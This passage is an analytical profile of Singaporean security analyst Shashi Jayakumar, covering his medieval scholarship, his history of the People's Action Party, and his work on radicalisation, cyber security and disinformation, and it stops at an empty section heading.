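# Shashi Jayakumar: the career and work of a Singapore security analyst

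## Historian and government official, 1994 to 2014

Shashi Jayakumar is a Singaporean security analyst who trained as a historian of Anglo-Saxon England. He joined Singapore's civil service in 2002 and headed the Centre of Excellence for National Security (CENS), a research centre, from 2015 to 2023. He works on terrorism, cyber security, disinformation and, more recently, artificial intelligence. He also wrote a long history of the People's Action Party (PAP), which has governed Singapore since 1959.

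Most of the dates below come from two speaker biographies: the Kyiv Security Forum's *Shashi Jayakumar* (2018) and one the National Press Foundation published in 2025. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, so these dates probably come from him. The two biographies agree wherever they overlap. The last entry comes from a host's introduction to a talk he gave in June 2025.

- 1994–2001: history at Oxford (BA 1997, D.Phil 2001)
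- 2002–2017: Singapore Administrative Service, mostly at the Ministry of Defence
- August 2011–July 2014: Senior Visiting Research Fellow, Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy
- 2014–July 2023: Senior Fellow, S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS)
- April 2015–July 2023: Head of CENS, which is part of RSIS
- August 2017–July 2023: also Executive Coordinator, Future Issues and Technology, at RSIS
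- From 2023: founder and executive director of a consultancy, SJK Geostrategic Advisory
- From 2025: Singapore's non-resident ambassador to Cuba

### The institutions

RSIS, part of Nanyang Technological University, is a graduate school and a think tank that researches security, defence and diplomacy. According to RSIS's *Welcome Message*, Tony Tan established its forerunner, the Institute of Defence and Strategic Studies, in July 1996, when he was deputy prime minister and minister for defence. RSIS opened in January 2007.

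CENS, one of the school's research centres, dates from April 2006. CENS's *About Us* gives its purpose as raising "the intellectual capital invested in strategising national security". In 2010, before Jayakumar arrived, it had nine permanent researchers under Kumar Ramakrishna, working on risk assessment, social resilience and homeland defence. RSIS's *CENS Activities 2010* also records a workshop that February on the political and social effects of rumours. The centre later organised itself into three programmes, on cyber and homeland defence, social resilience, and radicalisation. RSIS's *CENS' Role in National Security* describes a current remit that puts technology first. It covers cyber security, disinformation, emerging technologies, and "hybrid threats", which combine means such as hacking and economic pressure while staying below the level of open war.

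The centre is based at a university but works closely with the National Security Coordination Secretariat in the Prime Minister's Office, as the Dutch think tank HCSS noted when announcing a visit by a CENS team.

Jayakumar spent his government career in the Administrative Service, the corps of senior civil servants whom Singapore rotates through its ministries. The Public Service Division's *Public Service Leadership Careers* describes the aim as developing leaders with "whole-of-government perspectives". The service is small, with 330 members according to Chan (2026) in *Address by Head of Civil Service Chan Heng Kee at the Administrative Service Dinner*.

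### Eadwig and Edgar

Jayakumar's doctorate was in medieval history, and his published work in that field concerns the tenth-century English court under two brothers, Eadwig and Edgar. Eadwig, the elder, became king of the English in 955, aged about fifteen. In about 957 the kingdom split, and Edgar became king of the Mercians, in the midlands. When Eadwig died in 959, Edgar became king of the whole country and reigned until 975. Monastic writers remembered Edgar's reign as a golden age and Eadwig as a foolish boy who robbed the church.

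In *Eadwig and Edgar*, a chapter in a volume of essays on Edgar, Jayakumar (2008) tried to establish who the principal figures at Edgar's court were and how the king dealt with his nobles, which that monastic memory had obscured. He argued that this politics originated in the years just before Edgar's sole reign and was partly responsible for Eadwig's bad reputation.

The argument starts from the earliest attack on Eadwig, in Bishop Æthelwold's preface to an English translation of the Benedictine Rule. Æthelwold wrote that the young king had divided the kingdom through "the ignorance of childhood" and handed church lands to "rapacious strangers". Later writers built on the charge. In the twelfth century, William of Malmesbury blamed Eadwig for putting secular canons (clergy who did not live as monks) into Malmesbury and other houses. Æthelwold wrote between about 970 and 973, when Edgar was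 on the throne. Jayakumar concluded that it had become politically expedient under Edgar to campaign against Eadwig, his predecessor. He called the result a kind of *damnatio memoriae*, the Roman practice of condemning a dead ruler's memory.

The preface shows that the hostile account was current a decade or more after Eadwig's death, but not that it took hold "very quickly", as Jayakumar held. For that, he needs evidence of what Edgar did as well as what Edgar's bishop wrote. The fate of Eadwig's followers provides some of that evidence. Welton (2016), in *Edgar, King of the English 959–975*, a review of the volume, reports Jayakumar's finding that some of them suffered "the very personal enmity" of Edgar.

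Frederick Biggs, another contributor to the same book, argued that supporters of both brothers had envisaged a joint kingship from 955, and that churchmen who disliked non-linear succession later played down the arrangement. Jayakumar also thinks the surviving sources distort what happened, but he attributes the distortion to faction at court. If the two camps had agreed from the outset to share the kingdom, the rivalry on which Jayakumar's account depends is less likely. Welton observed that the two arguments are not necessarily compatible.

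Jayakumar had been a civil servant for six years when the chapter appeared. The book lists only "Singapore" beside his name, with no university.

### Into the Ministry of Defence

The account of how Jayakumar, a medievalist, came to work in defence is his own. He gave it on 23 June 2025 in a talk to fellows of the National Press Foundation, an American organisation that trains journalists. The fellows were studying international trade and related political risks, and Kevin Johnson of the foundation introduced him as a speaker on security threats. Jayakumar discussed his career, then terrorism in Singapore, then cyber security. National Press Foundation's *Shashi Jayakumar Transcript* (2025) records the talk.

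The talk is good evidence of how Jayakumar sees his own career and field, but its dates and figures need a second source. He was speaking informally and from memory, often joking, and the transcript garbles some of what he said. For instance, it gives the name of the Southeast Asian militant network Jemaah Islamiyah as "Jamaat-e-Islami", which is a different organisation.

By his account, he had wanted only to be an academic. He was finishing his doctorate on 11 September 2001, when he watched on television as the second tower of the World Trade Center fell. A fortnight or a month later (he could not remember which), he cold-called Singapore's Ministry of Defence and asked for work. The ministry gave him his first job, though he "had to do some fast talking" to explain what use it might have for an Anglo-Saxonist. The biographies are broadly consistent with this account, dating his doctorate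 to 2001 and the start of his government service to 2002.

Singapore's authorities uncovered a Jemaah Islamiyah plot in 2001, the same year as the September 11 attacks, so counter-terrorism became part of his work at the ministry, first as an analyst and later as a section head. Lawfare's biographical note, *Shashi Jayakumar*, also lists him as a research analyst there. He thought he was still at the ministry in 2007.

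His other postings were to the ministries of Manpower, of Information and the Arts, and of Community Development, Youth and Sports. The Kyiv Security Forum lists them without dates. They seem to have been shorter, since most of his government experience was in defence, according to the 2025 biography.

Jayakumar belonged to the Administrative Service until 2017, although he was at the Lee Kuan Yew School from 2011 and at RSIS from 2014. The dates overlap because he was on secondment, an arrangement under which an official works for another body while remaining in government service. The National Press Foundation describes him as "a secondee from government" at the Lee Kuan Yew School, and in the June 2025 talk he used the same term for his move to CENS. A newspaper report from the time, *Unvarnished account, minus some rough edges* (2013), also calls him a civil servant on secondment to the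 school. An author's note attached to the short party history that Jayakumar (2019) wrote with Albert Lau lists him as both a member of the Administrative Service and deputy head of CENS. That note must be older than the book, because by 2019 he had left the service and had been head of the centre for four years.

For roughly his first two years running CENS, a university research centre, Jayakumar was also a serving government official. That is a reason not to read his work from before 2017 as the view of an outsider, though it doesn't justify dismissing what he wrote there.

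### The history of the People's Action Party

Jayakumar's years at the Lee Kuan Yew School brought him close to its namesake, Singapore's founding prime minister and the dominant figure in the PAP for half a century. He joined a team of four *Straits Times* journalists who helped with research and editing for Lee's 2013 book *One Man's View of the World*. He and Sagar then edited *The Big Ideas of Lee Kuan Yew* (2014), a collection about Lee's thought. His book with Lau is a primer of about a hundred pages on the PAP from its founding (RSIS, *Singapore Chronicles*, 2019).

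*A History of the People's Action Party, 1985–2021* (2022) took Jayakumar ten years. It was published by NUS Press, the National University of Singapore's publishing house. The book was launched on 14 December 2021, so some catalogues give that year and others the copyright date of 2022. According to the 2018 biography, it was due out that year.

Lee asked for the book in mid-2011, shortly after an election in which the PAP had done badly. According to *Trust, pragmatism, renewal*, Grace Ho's 2021 interview with Jayakumar for *The Straits Times*, Lee wanted it to be more academic than *Men in White*, a 2009 history of the party by journalists, and to treat the PAP as a government as well as a party. He also wanted young people to be able to read it, because he feared they were losing sight of what Singapore's success depended on. There was a case for a more searching book than *Men in White*.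 A review in s/pores, *From People's Action Party to Men in White*, credited the earlier book with substantial research but called its attempt to complicate the victors' version of events "not fully realised". Lee died in March 2015 without seeing the new book.

The book begins in 1985 because of the December 1984 election, when the PAP's share of the vote fell by 12.9 percentage points to 64.8 per cent as the founding generation was handing over to its successors. It ends after the 2020 election, with another handover under way. The eight chapters, listed in Perlego's *A History of the People's Action Party, 1985-2021*, are in chronological order, and most run from one election to the next. The book has four main themes, according to RSIS's *A History of the People's Action Party, 1985-2021* (2021): leadership renewal, how the party communicates, its machinery for managing change, and economic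 and social policy.

Jayakumar's main claim is that the party has lasted because it responds to setbacks. He told Ho that after bad results, above all in 1984 and 2011, it had sped up its renewal rather than turning inward. After 1984 the party's post-mortem concluded that the government had "tempted fate" with unpopular measures, such as a proposal to raise the age for withdrawing pension savings from 55 to 60. A Feedback Unit and youth and women's wings followed. In 2011 the opposition Workers' Party won its first group representation constituency, a multi-member seat that parties contest as teams. The government then built more public housing, cooled the property market, widened health insurance and held its largest national consultation up to then. Jayakumar compares these reforms with those after 1984 rather than with the party's exercises of 2002 and 2003, because the party undertook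 those from strength, after a landslide.

Jayakumar sees trust as the basis of the party's responsiveness. Lee told him in a 2011 interview that trust in the party's ability to deliver mattered most, and Jayakumar writes of a "reservoir" of trust that lets the party make hard decisions and speak bluntly about them. He thinks this trust is harder to maintain than it was. In his account, the 1990s were the last decade in which the government could definitively control public debate. He also noted that the discontent of 2020 was new in kind because it came partly from a wish for other voices in parliament, which better policy may not satisfy.

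A less flattering explanation of the same record is that a governing party can penalize voters for opposing it. Much of the evidence for this is also in the book. After 1991 the PAP came to believe that its supporters should gain something and its opponents should lose something. Under the "votes-for-upgrading" strategy, districts that had voted for the party got improvements to their public housing first, and the number of places in party-run kindergartens fell in opposition wards. After its 1997 victory, the party concluded that upgrading may have made the difference. Jayakumar dates the decline of this inducement to 2001, when it failed to unseat either of two opposition members. If he is right, the later victories need another explanation, and responsiveness is a plausible one. For the 1990s, the two explanations are hard to separate.

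The book's sources are its great strength, but also what a sceptic would question. Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, said in *PM Lee Hsien Loong at Launch of "A History ..."* (2021) that Jayakumar had gone through party materials and government papers from the National Archives and had interviewed more than 60 PAP leaders and activists. Rice Media counted 62 interviews with named people in *What Does It Take to Write a Historical Tome for the PAP?* Some took years to arrange. Ong Pang Boon, the last surviving member of the first cabinet, agreed to go on the record only in January 2020.

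Jayakumar could not rely on memory alone, so he checked people's recollections against other evidence, much as a medievalist might. After J.B. Jeyaretnam of the opposition won a by-election in 1981, Lee Kuan Yew asked the PAP's members of parliament which of them would hand over the local community centres to Jeyaretnam. Some raised their hands. The question was a test, as the leadership had already decided against handing them over. Jayakumar worked out from witnesses and surviving papers roughly who had raised a hand, then found that some of those people could not remember doing so.

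The opposition's side is nearly absent from the book. He approached three opposition figures, but two declined and the third would speak only off the record. He is also the son of S. Jayakumar, a former deputy prime minister. He told Rice Media that he does not regard himself as the party's historian, that Lee gave him no instructions on content, and that he might have refused an official commission from the party. The passages on upgrading and kindergartens count in his favour, since an official party history could easily have left them out. Still, he wrote the book at the request of the party's founder, and his access came with that request. Readers outside the party cannot easily check the internal documents behind the book's best parts.

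Most of the people who first praised Jayakumar's *History* were not impartial. The prime minister called it "a scholarly tome" at the launch. The diplomat Chan Heng Chee, whom Jayakumar had interviewed for the book, endorsed it, as did the journalist Bertha Henson, who said she had enjoyed it "immensely" and recommended it to all citizens. Ho found the account of the party's strategies dispassionate. A writer for Rice Media thought the book less exciting than much other local history and found some of the best material in the notes, which together with the bibliography and appendices fill almost half of its 782 pages. The writer expected the party's critics to get the most use out of it.

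## Head of CENS: from terrorism to cyber security, 2015 to 2023

Jayakumar took over CENS on 1 April 2015 from Kumar Ramakrishna, who had led it from the start, according to *Kumar Ramakrishna*, a profile by CRIC, an Oxford centre that studies conflict. In August 2017 he took on a second post, Executive Coordinator, Future Issues and Technology. The Kyiv Security Forum doesn't describe its duties, but the title suggests he was to look ahead at how technology would affect security. From January 2019 he also represented Singapore on the human rights commission of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, according to RSIS's *New Faces for ASEAN Human Rights Commission* (2019).

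The centre's social resilience programme, one of its three research programmes, was more closely connected with terrorism than its name suggests. In his June 2025 talk to the National Press Foundation, Jayakumar recalled that the government's great worry in the mid-2000s was that Singapore's communities might turn on each other after an attack in which members of one ethnic group killed many people from another. After the London bombings of July 2005, Singapore's agencies began studying how other mixed societies had recovered, and CENS opened nine months after the bombings.

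### Three phases of radicalisation

Jayakumar divides the history of radicalisation in Singapore into three phases: Jemaah Islamiyah (JI), then supporters of Islamic State (ISIS), then the far right.

The Internal Security Department (ISD), Singapore's domestic intelligence agency, arrested 13 JI members in late 2001 and more in 2002. They had planned to use truck bombs against the American and Israeli embassies and buildings that housed American firms. According to Karyawan, a magazine for Singapore's Muslims, they also meant to attack shuttle buses that took American officers and their families to Yishun metro station. The introduction to *Deradicalisation in Singapore* (2020), a report Jayakumar wrote for ICSR, a research centre at King's College London, also lists government ministries among the targets.

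JI recruited these men face to face. According to Jayakumar, a charismatic acquaintance would call the local mosque boring and offer to show a man the real religion, making him feel part of a select group.

Jayakumar (2021), in *Singapore's "Deradicalisation" Model*, dates the next phase from 2007, when the authorities started to find people who had radicalised themselves online. One early case surprised officials because the man had attended Raffles, one of the country's most prestigious schools, which Jayakumar also attended. Detentions increased from 2014 as ISIS attracted followers. Jayakumar says the internet played a direct part in every Singaporean case since 2007 that he has studied.

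These newer radicals were younger than the JI men, and for the first time they included women. Before 2014 the youngest person the authorities had dealt with was 20. Between 2015 and 2019 they investigated seven youths aged 16 to 19. By June 2025 the total aged 20 or under since 2015 had reached 17, including one aged 14, according to the Internal Security Department's *Singapore Terrorism Threat Assessment Report 2025* (2025).

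Radicalisation also became quicker, though perhaps not steadily. Jayakumar's 2021 note gives an official estimate that it once took about 22 months, but nine in the ISIS era. ISD's later averages are 24 months before 2015 and 12 months for 2021 to 2025. Both sets of figures show a large fall, but neither shows that radicalisation is still getting faster.

Jayakumar also thinks ISIS supporters tend to understand their religion less well than the JI men did. He found that Anwar al-Awlaki, a well-known jihadist preacher, featured in only about 10 to 20 per cent of the Singapore cases. He gives more weight to preachers who don't call for violence but tell Muslims they cannot live in a secular society or even wish their Christian friends a merry Christmas.

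The far-right phase began in December 2020, when ISD detained a 16-year-old Protestant of Indian descent. He had planned to kill Muslims at two mosques with a machete on 15 March 2021, the second anniversary of the attacks in which Brenton Tarrant murdered 51 people at mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Jayakumar called it the first case of its type in Southeast Asia. The boy had no known contact with other extremists. He had searched for violent material online and found ISIS propaganda, including footage of its fighters executing Ethiopian Christians. The propaganda helped convince him that Islam threatened his own faith.

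By June 2025 ISD had dealt with four far-right youths, all influenced by Tarrant. ISD describes the two most recent as "East Asian supremacists" who feared that Malays and Muslims would replace the Chinese majority in Singapore, and who were ready to attack Muslims at home. Jayakumar said in his talk that a couple of the later youths wanted to fight abroad for white people in a race war, which doesn't fit ISD's description of these two.

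Jayakumar asked his audience why all the documented far-right cases in Southeast Asia were Singaporean. This may be partly because Singapore detains people while they are still planning and then publicises the cases. A country that acted only after a crime, or publicised fewer cases, would have fewer on record.

The three phases are useful as long as they aren't treated as replacing one another. The 2007 change was in how people became radicals, while the 2020 change was in what some of them believed. The far-right youths also radicalised themselves online, so there are only two phases by method. The far right hasn't displaced the earlier cause either. Five of the eight Singaporeans whom the Internal Security Department (ISD) detained or restricted between July 2025 and September 2026 were ISIS supporters, according to its *Singapore Terrorism Threat Assessment Report 2026* (2026).

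Jayakumar's forecasts have proved fairly accurate. In 2021 he wrote that Western trends might appear in Asia, such as incels (men who resent lacking sexual partners and come to hate women) and people with "mixed or unstable ideologies". The 2026 report records Singapore's first three cases of "composite" extremism. All three people were under 21, and the beliefs ISD found among them included far-right, far-left and incel ideas.

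He has also asked who counts as radicalised. In 2016 news broke that a Chinese-born Singaporean with a failed business had tried to join Kurdish militia fighting ISIS. The authorities detained him briefly. Jayakumar left open whether the man was a radical. ISD has since handled a similar case, in which a man wanted to take up arms for Turkey against Greece. It issued an order restricting him but did not consider him radicalised, because he showed no deep commitment to an extremist ideology.

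### Rehabilitation

Many Singaporean Muslims at first found it hard to believe that the JI men came from their own community, and some suspected a government plot to discredit it. Officials spent years discussing the matter with them in private. In 2002 and 2003 some senior clerics decided that the community had to take some responsibility and formed what became the Religious Rehabilitation Group (RRG), whose volunteers counsel detainees. Jayakumar stresses that Muslims have to see the group as their own initiative, though the government gives it some help.

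The programme works alongside two kinds of order under the Internal Security Act. A detention order puts a person in custody without trial. A restriction order leaves a person free but requires them to get approval to move house, change jobs or go abroad. Detainees usually move to a restriction order on release, and the authorities can detain them again if they relapse.

Detainees see a religious counsellor at least once a month. ISD's psychologists work with them on their attitudes to violence and the reasoning behind their beliefs. Their families visit every week, and a coalition of Muslim organisations, the Inter-Agency Aftercare Group, helps the families with money, counselling and finding work. Jayakumar thinks this support also changes minds, because a man who regards the government as his enemy begins to question what he is fighting for when his wife and children tell him they are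 being well looked after.

Religious counselling has been less effective with ISIS supporters than with JI members. A JI member might listen to a respected cleric, but a young ISIS supporter, as Jayakumar describes him, is more likely to reply that he is a fighter and that his side has clerics too. Jayakumar compares religion in these cases to the first few lines of code, and says the deeper problems are with family, friends or coping in general. The mentoring scheme that ISD started for youths in 2016 deals with these problems, and the help can be as simple as assistance with homework.

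The first far-right detainee tested whether a programme designed for Muslims could accommodate a non-Muslim. Jayakumar predicted in 2021 that the programme would need adjusting more than reinventing, and he doubted that religious counselling should come first for a boy with no reported history of devotion. ISD's later account broadly supports his view. A pastor talked to the boy, and psychologists addressed his low self-esteem and his tolerance of violence. At least five tutors, some of them RRG volunteers with teaching qualifications, gave him weekly lessons. He did well in his examinations, and ISD released him in January 2024.

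In the 2025 talk, Jayakumar put the programme's success rate at 85 to 90 per cent for JI detainees, meaning that this share had been freed and were working members of society. He said the estimate was his own, since the government seldom releases data. He had cited a similar official figure in his 2021 note, 88 per cent for 40 JI-linked detainees, from a 2018 newspaper report about the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam. The latest official total covers detainees of every kind.

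| Date | Detainees covered | Released | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 40 linked to JI | 88% | Jayakumar |
| 2018 | Self-radicalised since 2007 | 25% | Jayakumar |
| Early 2021 | All 88 since 2002 | 68 (77%) | Jayakumar |
| June 2025 | All 102 since 2002 | 85 (83%) | Internal Security Department |

Much of the gap between 88 and 25 per cent may be due to timing, although it seems to show, as officials have concluded, that self-radicalised people are much harder to rehabilitate. Jayakumar estimated that JI detainees spent four or five years in custody on average. Many of the ISIS supporters had been held for less time than that in 2018, because their detentions began to increase only in 2014.

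The 2025 total supports this reading, since only 17 people were still in custody. Even if all 17 were self-radicalised and JI accounted for 40 to 50 of the 102 detainees, roughly the range of Jayakumar's figures, at least two-thirds of the non-JI detainees would have been released. Both known relapses involved self-radicalised people, which is better evidence that they are harder to rehabilitate, but two cases are not many.

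Release is also an imperfect measure of success, because the authorities who run the programme decide who has made enough progress to leave. Jayakumar acknowledges that researchers cannot interview the detainees. The small number of known relapses is better evidence that the programme works, although supervision after release may have prevented others. Nobody outside the government can say how much of the result is due to counselling and how much to the threat of another detention.

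### Detention without trial

Critics object that under this system the state can imprison people without proving anything against them in court. Jayakumar first replies that there is oversight, since a detainee can challenge the order before a judge. This safeguard is limited, because since 1989 the Act has allowed courts to check only whether the government followed the required procedure, not whether the detainee was really dangerous.

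Jayakumar's better argument is that, in the circumstances of 2001, public trials of the JI men would have had a "terrible" outcome and relations between Singapore's races would not have survived them. The government chose instead to hold the men out of public view and try to change their minds. He added that he was not privy to the decision.

The argument has some force, given how many Muslims then suspected a plot. But an open trial can also answer such suspicions, because the public sees the evidence. And even if he is right about 2001, it is hard to see why trying one self-radicalised teenager today would endanger the country's racial peace. In such cases, detention without trial has to be defended as a means of rehabilitation, which doesn't obviously require it. *The Singapore Model*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that Britain look at Singapore's long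 engagement with detainees as it rethinks how to manage its own terrorism offenders. If the method can be used with people convicted in court, Singapore too could in principle try suspects openly and still rehabilitate them.

ISD depends on families to report early signs, yet in its 2024 survey only about 38 per cent of respondents said they would contact the authorities if a loved one seemed to be radicalising. One reason may be fear of what would happen to a son or brother. ISD tells families that it can refer people early to counselling without using the Act, and Jayakumar's 2021 note describes Muslim schoolboys whose relatives approached RRG counsellors, who persuaded the boys to change their minds.

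Jayakumar edited the essay collection *Terrorism, Radicalisation & Countering Violent Extremism* (2019), but the 2020 report and the 2021 note are better sources for his own position.

### The cyber programme and SingHealth

Jayakumar's chapter *Cyber Attacks by Terrorists and Other Malevolent Actors* (2021) appeared in the *Handbook of Terrorism Prevention and Preparedness*, edited by Alex Schmid. He argues that groups such as al-Qaeda and ISIS may want to cause mass death or destruction by computer but have not acquired the means, which for the most part only states have. He therefore considers anyone capable of such an attack, not only terrorists, with case studies of Estonia, Singapore and the United States. ISD's 2026 report includes a Singapore youth who had attempted cyber attacks. That shows intent, which Jayakumar never doubted, though AI tools may yet bring terrorists closer to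 having the means.

By then CENS had been working on cyber security for some years. Jayakumar set up its programme in 2015 and believes it was the first at a think tank. He recalled that funding for such work had been almost impossible to find because people did not think there was a problem. The government founded its Cyber Security Agency (CSA) in the same year, and CENS worked closely with it. Jayakumar thinks a major hack of the foreign ministry in 2014 prompted the agency's creation, but he called this speculation.

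The attacks continued after the new agency was set up. In 2018 hackers stole the data of 1.5 million patients of SingHealth, a large public healthcare group. It was the most serious breach of personal data in Singapore's history, according to *What Do Radicalization and Cyber Attacks Have in Common?* (2025), the National Press Foundation's summary of Jayakumar's talk. The hackers repeatedly looked up the records of the prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong. Jayakumar suspects that they wanted Singapore to notice. The public report on the breach attributed it to a state without naming one.

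Jayakumar blames the failure on the response team at IHiS, the company that ran SingHealth's computer systems, not on CSA. The team did not understand what was happening on its own network. One employee, more resourceful than the rest, began to realise that something was wrong, but she had no way of understanding what a state was capable of.

Jayakumar also draws a wider lesson about government, that once a country has set up an agency for a problem, every other agency is tempted to think that someone else is taking care of it. David Koh, CSA's chief executive, often calls cyber security a team sport. Jayakumar agrees, and also supports Koh's advice to "assume breach", which means working on the basis that an intruder is already inside and making sure that essential services can carry on.

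This reading of the case is sensible, though friendly to CSA, with which his centre had worked for years. If a central agency's existence makes others complacent, correcting that complacency is surely part of the agency's job.

Jayakumar cited CSA surveys in which Singaporeans overestimated their ability to spot phishing messages. He attributes this to the country's unusual safety, which gives people little practice in being suspicious. Jayakumar, who was an infantry officer during his own national service, is more confident about the next generation of defenders, because conscripts with an aptitude for computing can now serve in cyber defence.

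### Who passes on a warning

Jayakumar's most interesting claim about his two subjects is that other countries will warn Singapore about terrorists more readily than about hackers.

He bases the terrorism half on the JI case and gives three reasons why the plot failed. First, a suspect already under surveillance fled to Afghanistan after 11 September, where the Northern Alliance, an Afghan force fighting the Taliban, captured him, and information from his interrogators reached Singapore. Second, a member of Singapore's Muslim community came forward. Third, American forces searched the bombed house of an al-Qaeda leader, found a surveillance video of a Singapore metro station, and passed it on. The video had been made to win al-Qaeda's approval for an attack. The transcript gives the house owner's name as Mohamed Atta, but Atta was one of the hijackers who died on 11 September. Jayakumar almost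 certainly meant Mohammed Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief, whom an American air strike killed that November.

Jayakumar argues that if a friendly country notices hackers inside a Singapore ministry's network, it may keep quiet because it might want to use the same way in one day. No government has a comparable reason to keep quiet about a bomb plot. The hackers may even work for a friendly government. Jayakumar says that groups linked to Southeast Asian states are active in the region, and that Singapore is usually on very good terms with those states.

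A later case partly supports the point about terrorism. In 2014 al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen chose an Indonesian militant, Yudi Lukito Kurniawan, to lead an attack on the Singapore Exchange. ISD received its first intelligence about the plot in 2016 and worked with foreign partners to identify those involved. Indonesian police arrested Yudi in August 2024. But Singapore had kept him out without that cooperation. Border officers turned him away in February 2015, before they knew of any plot, because his history with JI had put him on a watchlist. In the JI case, too, Jayakumar considers the local informant more important than either of the foreign leads. So allies do share warnings about terrorism, but Singapore would be unwise to count on getting them in time.

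The cyber half is harder to test, because a country's silence about an intrusion it saw would rarely come to light, and Jayakumar offered no example. However, the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in 2018 that Dutch intelligence had penetrated a Russian hacking group and, in 2014, warned the United States as the group was breaking into the State Department. Security companies also publish what they learn about state hackers, as Jayakumar noted of Mandiant and FireEye, and doing so can win them customers.

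However, the Dutch and the Americans are treaty allies, and Russia was an adversary of both. Singapore tries to stay on good terms with nearly everyone, so fewer of its partners would see an intruder in its networks as their own enemy. Jayakumar's argument is most convincing for a country in that position, but it is too strong as a general rule about allies.

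## Disinformation and foreign interference, 2017 to 2023

Jayakumar traces Singapore's concern with disinformation to Donald Trump's election in November 2016. Reports soon followed that Russia had interfered, and that the British data company Cambridge Analytica had profiled American voters. CENS had already studied rumours, but its analysts now had to consider that a foreign state might be spreading them. In August 2017, Jayakumar's *Disinformation* asked whether state-sponsored campaigns should rank with terrorism and cyber attacks as a threat to national security.

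Events involving Singapore probably mattered too. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore and Foreign Interference* lists a campaign against Singapore in 2016 and 2017, which the ministry blames on an unnamed country. On 4 August 2017, ten days before Jayakumar's commentary appeared, the ministry announced that it was expelling Huang Jing, a professor at the Lee Kuan Yew School. It called him an agent of influence for a foreign country, which it also didn't name.

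### Appeals to one community

Jayakumar was struck that the Russian accounts in the American case had backed both sides. In *Written Representation 59* (2018), his evidence to a parliamentary committee, he noted that they had supported Trump, Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and had posted both for and against gay rights. He concluded that the accounts were meant more to divide Americans than to help any one cause.

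A state that wants to interfere in another country looks for existing divisions, and in Singapore the obvious ones are race and religion. Jayakumar warned that an aggressor could "peel off" one ethnic or religious group by appealing to old historical and cultural loyalties, then set it against other groups or the government. He called Singapore a possible "sandbox for subversion". The country is also rich in data and very well connected, so such messages would be easy to target and would spread quickly.

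He did not say in 2018 which community he meant. The same document describes China's "50 cent army", which by some estimates fabricates over 400 million social media comments a year, but its section on Singapore doesn't name China as a possible aggressor. He was more direct in his June 2025 talk to the National Press Foundation. About three-quarters of Singaporeans are ethnically Chinese, and he said that although they are very different from people in China, some respond to China's "civilizational call".

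An Indonesian group called Saracen sold smears to order, and by one estimate a single popular post could earn it $7,500. Jayakumar also told the committee that neighbouring states might use such methods against Singapore if relations broke down, and that an aggressor would put them in place long before it needed them.

There is decent evidence that these divisions exist. Mathew Mathews, a researcher at the Institute of Policy Studies, told the committee about a survey in which nearly two in five non-Muslims said they would view Muslims with suspicion after a terrorist attack planned by a foreign Muslim organisation.

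The evidence that online campaigns can exploit such divisions is weaker. Jayakumar cited a study in which an algorithm using 300 of a person's Facebook "likes" judged their personality better than their spouse did, but that does not show that it could change the person's mind. He nevertheless wrote that individual targeting "has corroded the democratic process". In a 2023 paper in *Nature Communications*, Gregory Eady and colleagues found no measurable link between seeing Russian accounts' posts on Twitter in 2016 and changes in attitudes or votes.

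Jayakumar's argument about Singapore can still hold, because it doesn't depend on disinformation changing many minds. A few angry people can do serious damage to race relations. In one American case that the committee cited, foreign-run accounts organised a protest against an Islamic library and a counter-protest at the same time and place. Real people turned up to both, and the operation reportedly cost $200.

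### The Select Committee

Parliament set up the Select Committee on Deliberate Online Falsehoods in January 2018. One of its ten members, Pritam Singh of the Workers' Party, was from the opposition. Jayakumar testified on 15 March as the first witness of the second day, according to the Parliament of Singapore's *Select Committee on Deliberate Online Falsehoods*. Three of his CENS colleagues also gave public evidence (CENS, 2019).

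Jayakumar meant his written recommendations to complement a law. He left legislation to a separate paper by RSIS researchers, but warned that governments would find it hard to act without "government overreach". He expected the German law and a planned French one to be highly politicised. He also thought it would be hard to justify broad powers to a public that had known decades of calm and might not see the threat.

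The questioning was friendly. K. Shanmugam, the minister for law and home affairs, had quoted Jayakumar's submission approvingly the day before, and he adopted the "sandbox" phrase. They differed mildly about newspapers. Jayakumar wanted to find ways to support *The Straits Times* and the Chinese-language *Lianhe Zaobao* so that the public would again see them as the pre-eminent news sources, "bar none". Shanmugam cited figures showing that the combined print and digital circulation of *The Straits Times* had risen slightly, from 378,400 in 2015 to 383,600 in 2017. He agreed that trusted newspapers were necessary but said they were no "silver bullet", as Mohamad Salleh reported in *Select Committee on Deliberate Online Falsehoods* (2018).

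Critics of a new law met more resistance. On 27 March, four activists and content producers argued that Singapore didn't need one, and Edwin Tong, a committee member from the PAP, spent over five hours trying to change their minds.

The committee made 22 recommendations that September, and the government accepted them in principle. Several resemble Jayakumar's proposals.

| Jayakumar's proposal | The committee's recommendation |
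|---|---|
| A fact-checking body with public participation, not necessarily run by government | A fact-checking coalition of media organisations, with the government's role left open |
| A Southeast Asian centre of excellence for hybrid threats and disinformation | A national strategy against state-sponsored disinformation |
| More critical thinking in schools | A national framework for schools that also covers how disinformation works |
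| Support for *The Straits Times* and *Lianhe Zaobao* | Better training and common professional standards across the news media |
| More face-to-face discussion between people who disagree | "Safe spaces" for discussing sensitive issues |

He does not deserve sole credit for any of these. The committee received 169 written submissions, and fact-checking and media literacy were popular suggestions from the first day. The committee did not adopt his most distinctive ideas, the regional centre and special support for two named newspapers.

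### Did Facebook's testimony lead to the law?

The committee's most important recommendation was a new law that could halt a falsehood's spread within hours. Parliament passed the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA) in May 2019. Jayakumar says the law "can be directly traced" to an exchange on 22 March 2018 between Shanmugam and Simon Milner, Facebook's head of public policy for the Asia-Pacific. As Jayakumar remembers it, Facebook told the committee that content was not its business, and the government concluded that it could not trust the platforms.

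The Parliament of Singapore's *Report of the Select Committee on Deliberate Online Falsehoods* noted that Facebook, Twitter and Google had confirmed they would not generally remove content for being false unless a law required it, and said this "also showed the need for legislation". According to The Straits Times' *Social media execs face panel on fake news* (2018), Milner had further damaged Facebook's credibility by admitting that it was wrong not to tell users sooner that Cambridge Analytica had obtained their data.

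The government had been leaning towards a law well before Milner appeared. Shanmugam had said in June 2017 that he expected to introduce one the following year. On 15 March, a week before the Facebook hearing, he asked another witness what a country like Singapore could do if the platforms said no. Facebook's testimony gave him a good answer to people who thought voluntary action would be enough, but POFMA would probably exist without it.

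### How the two laws work

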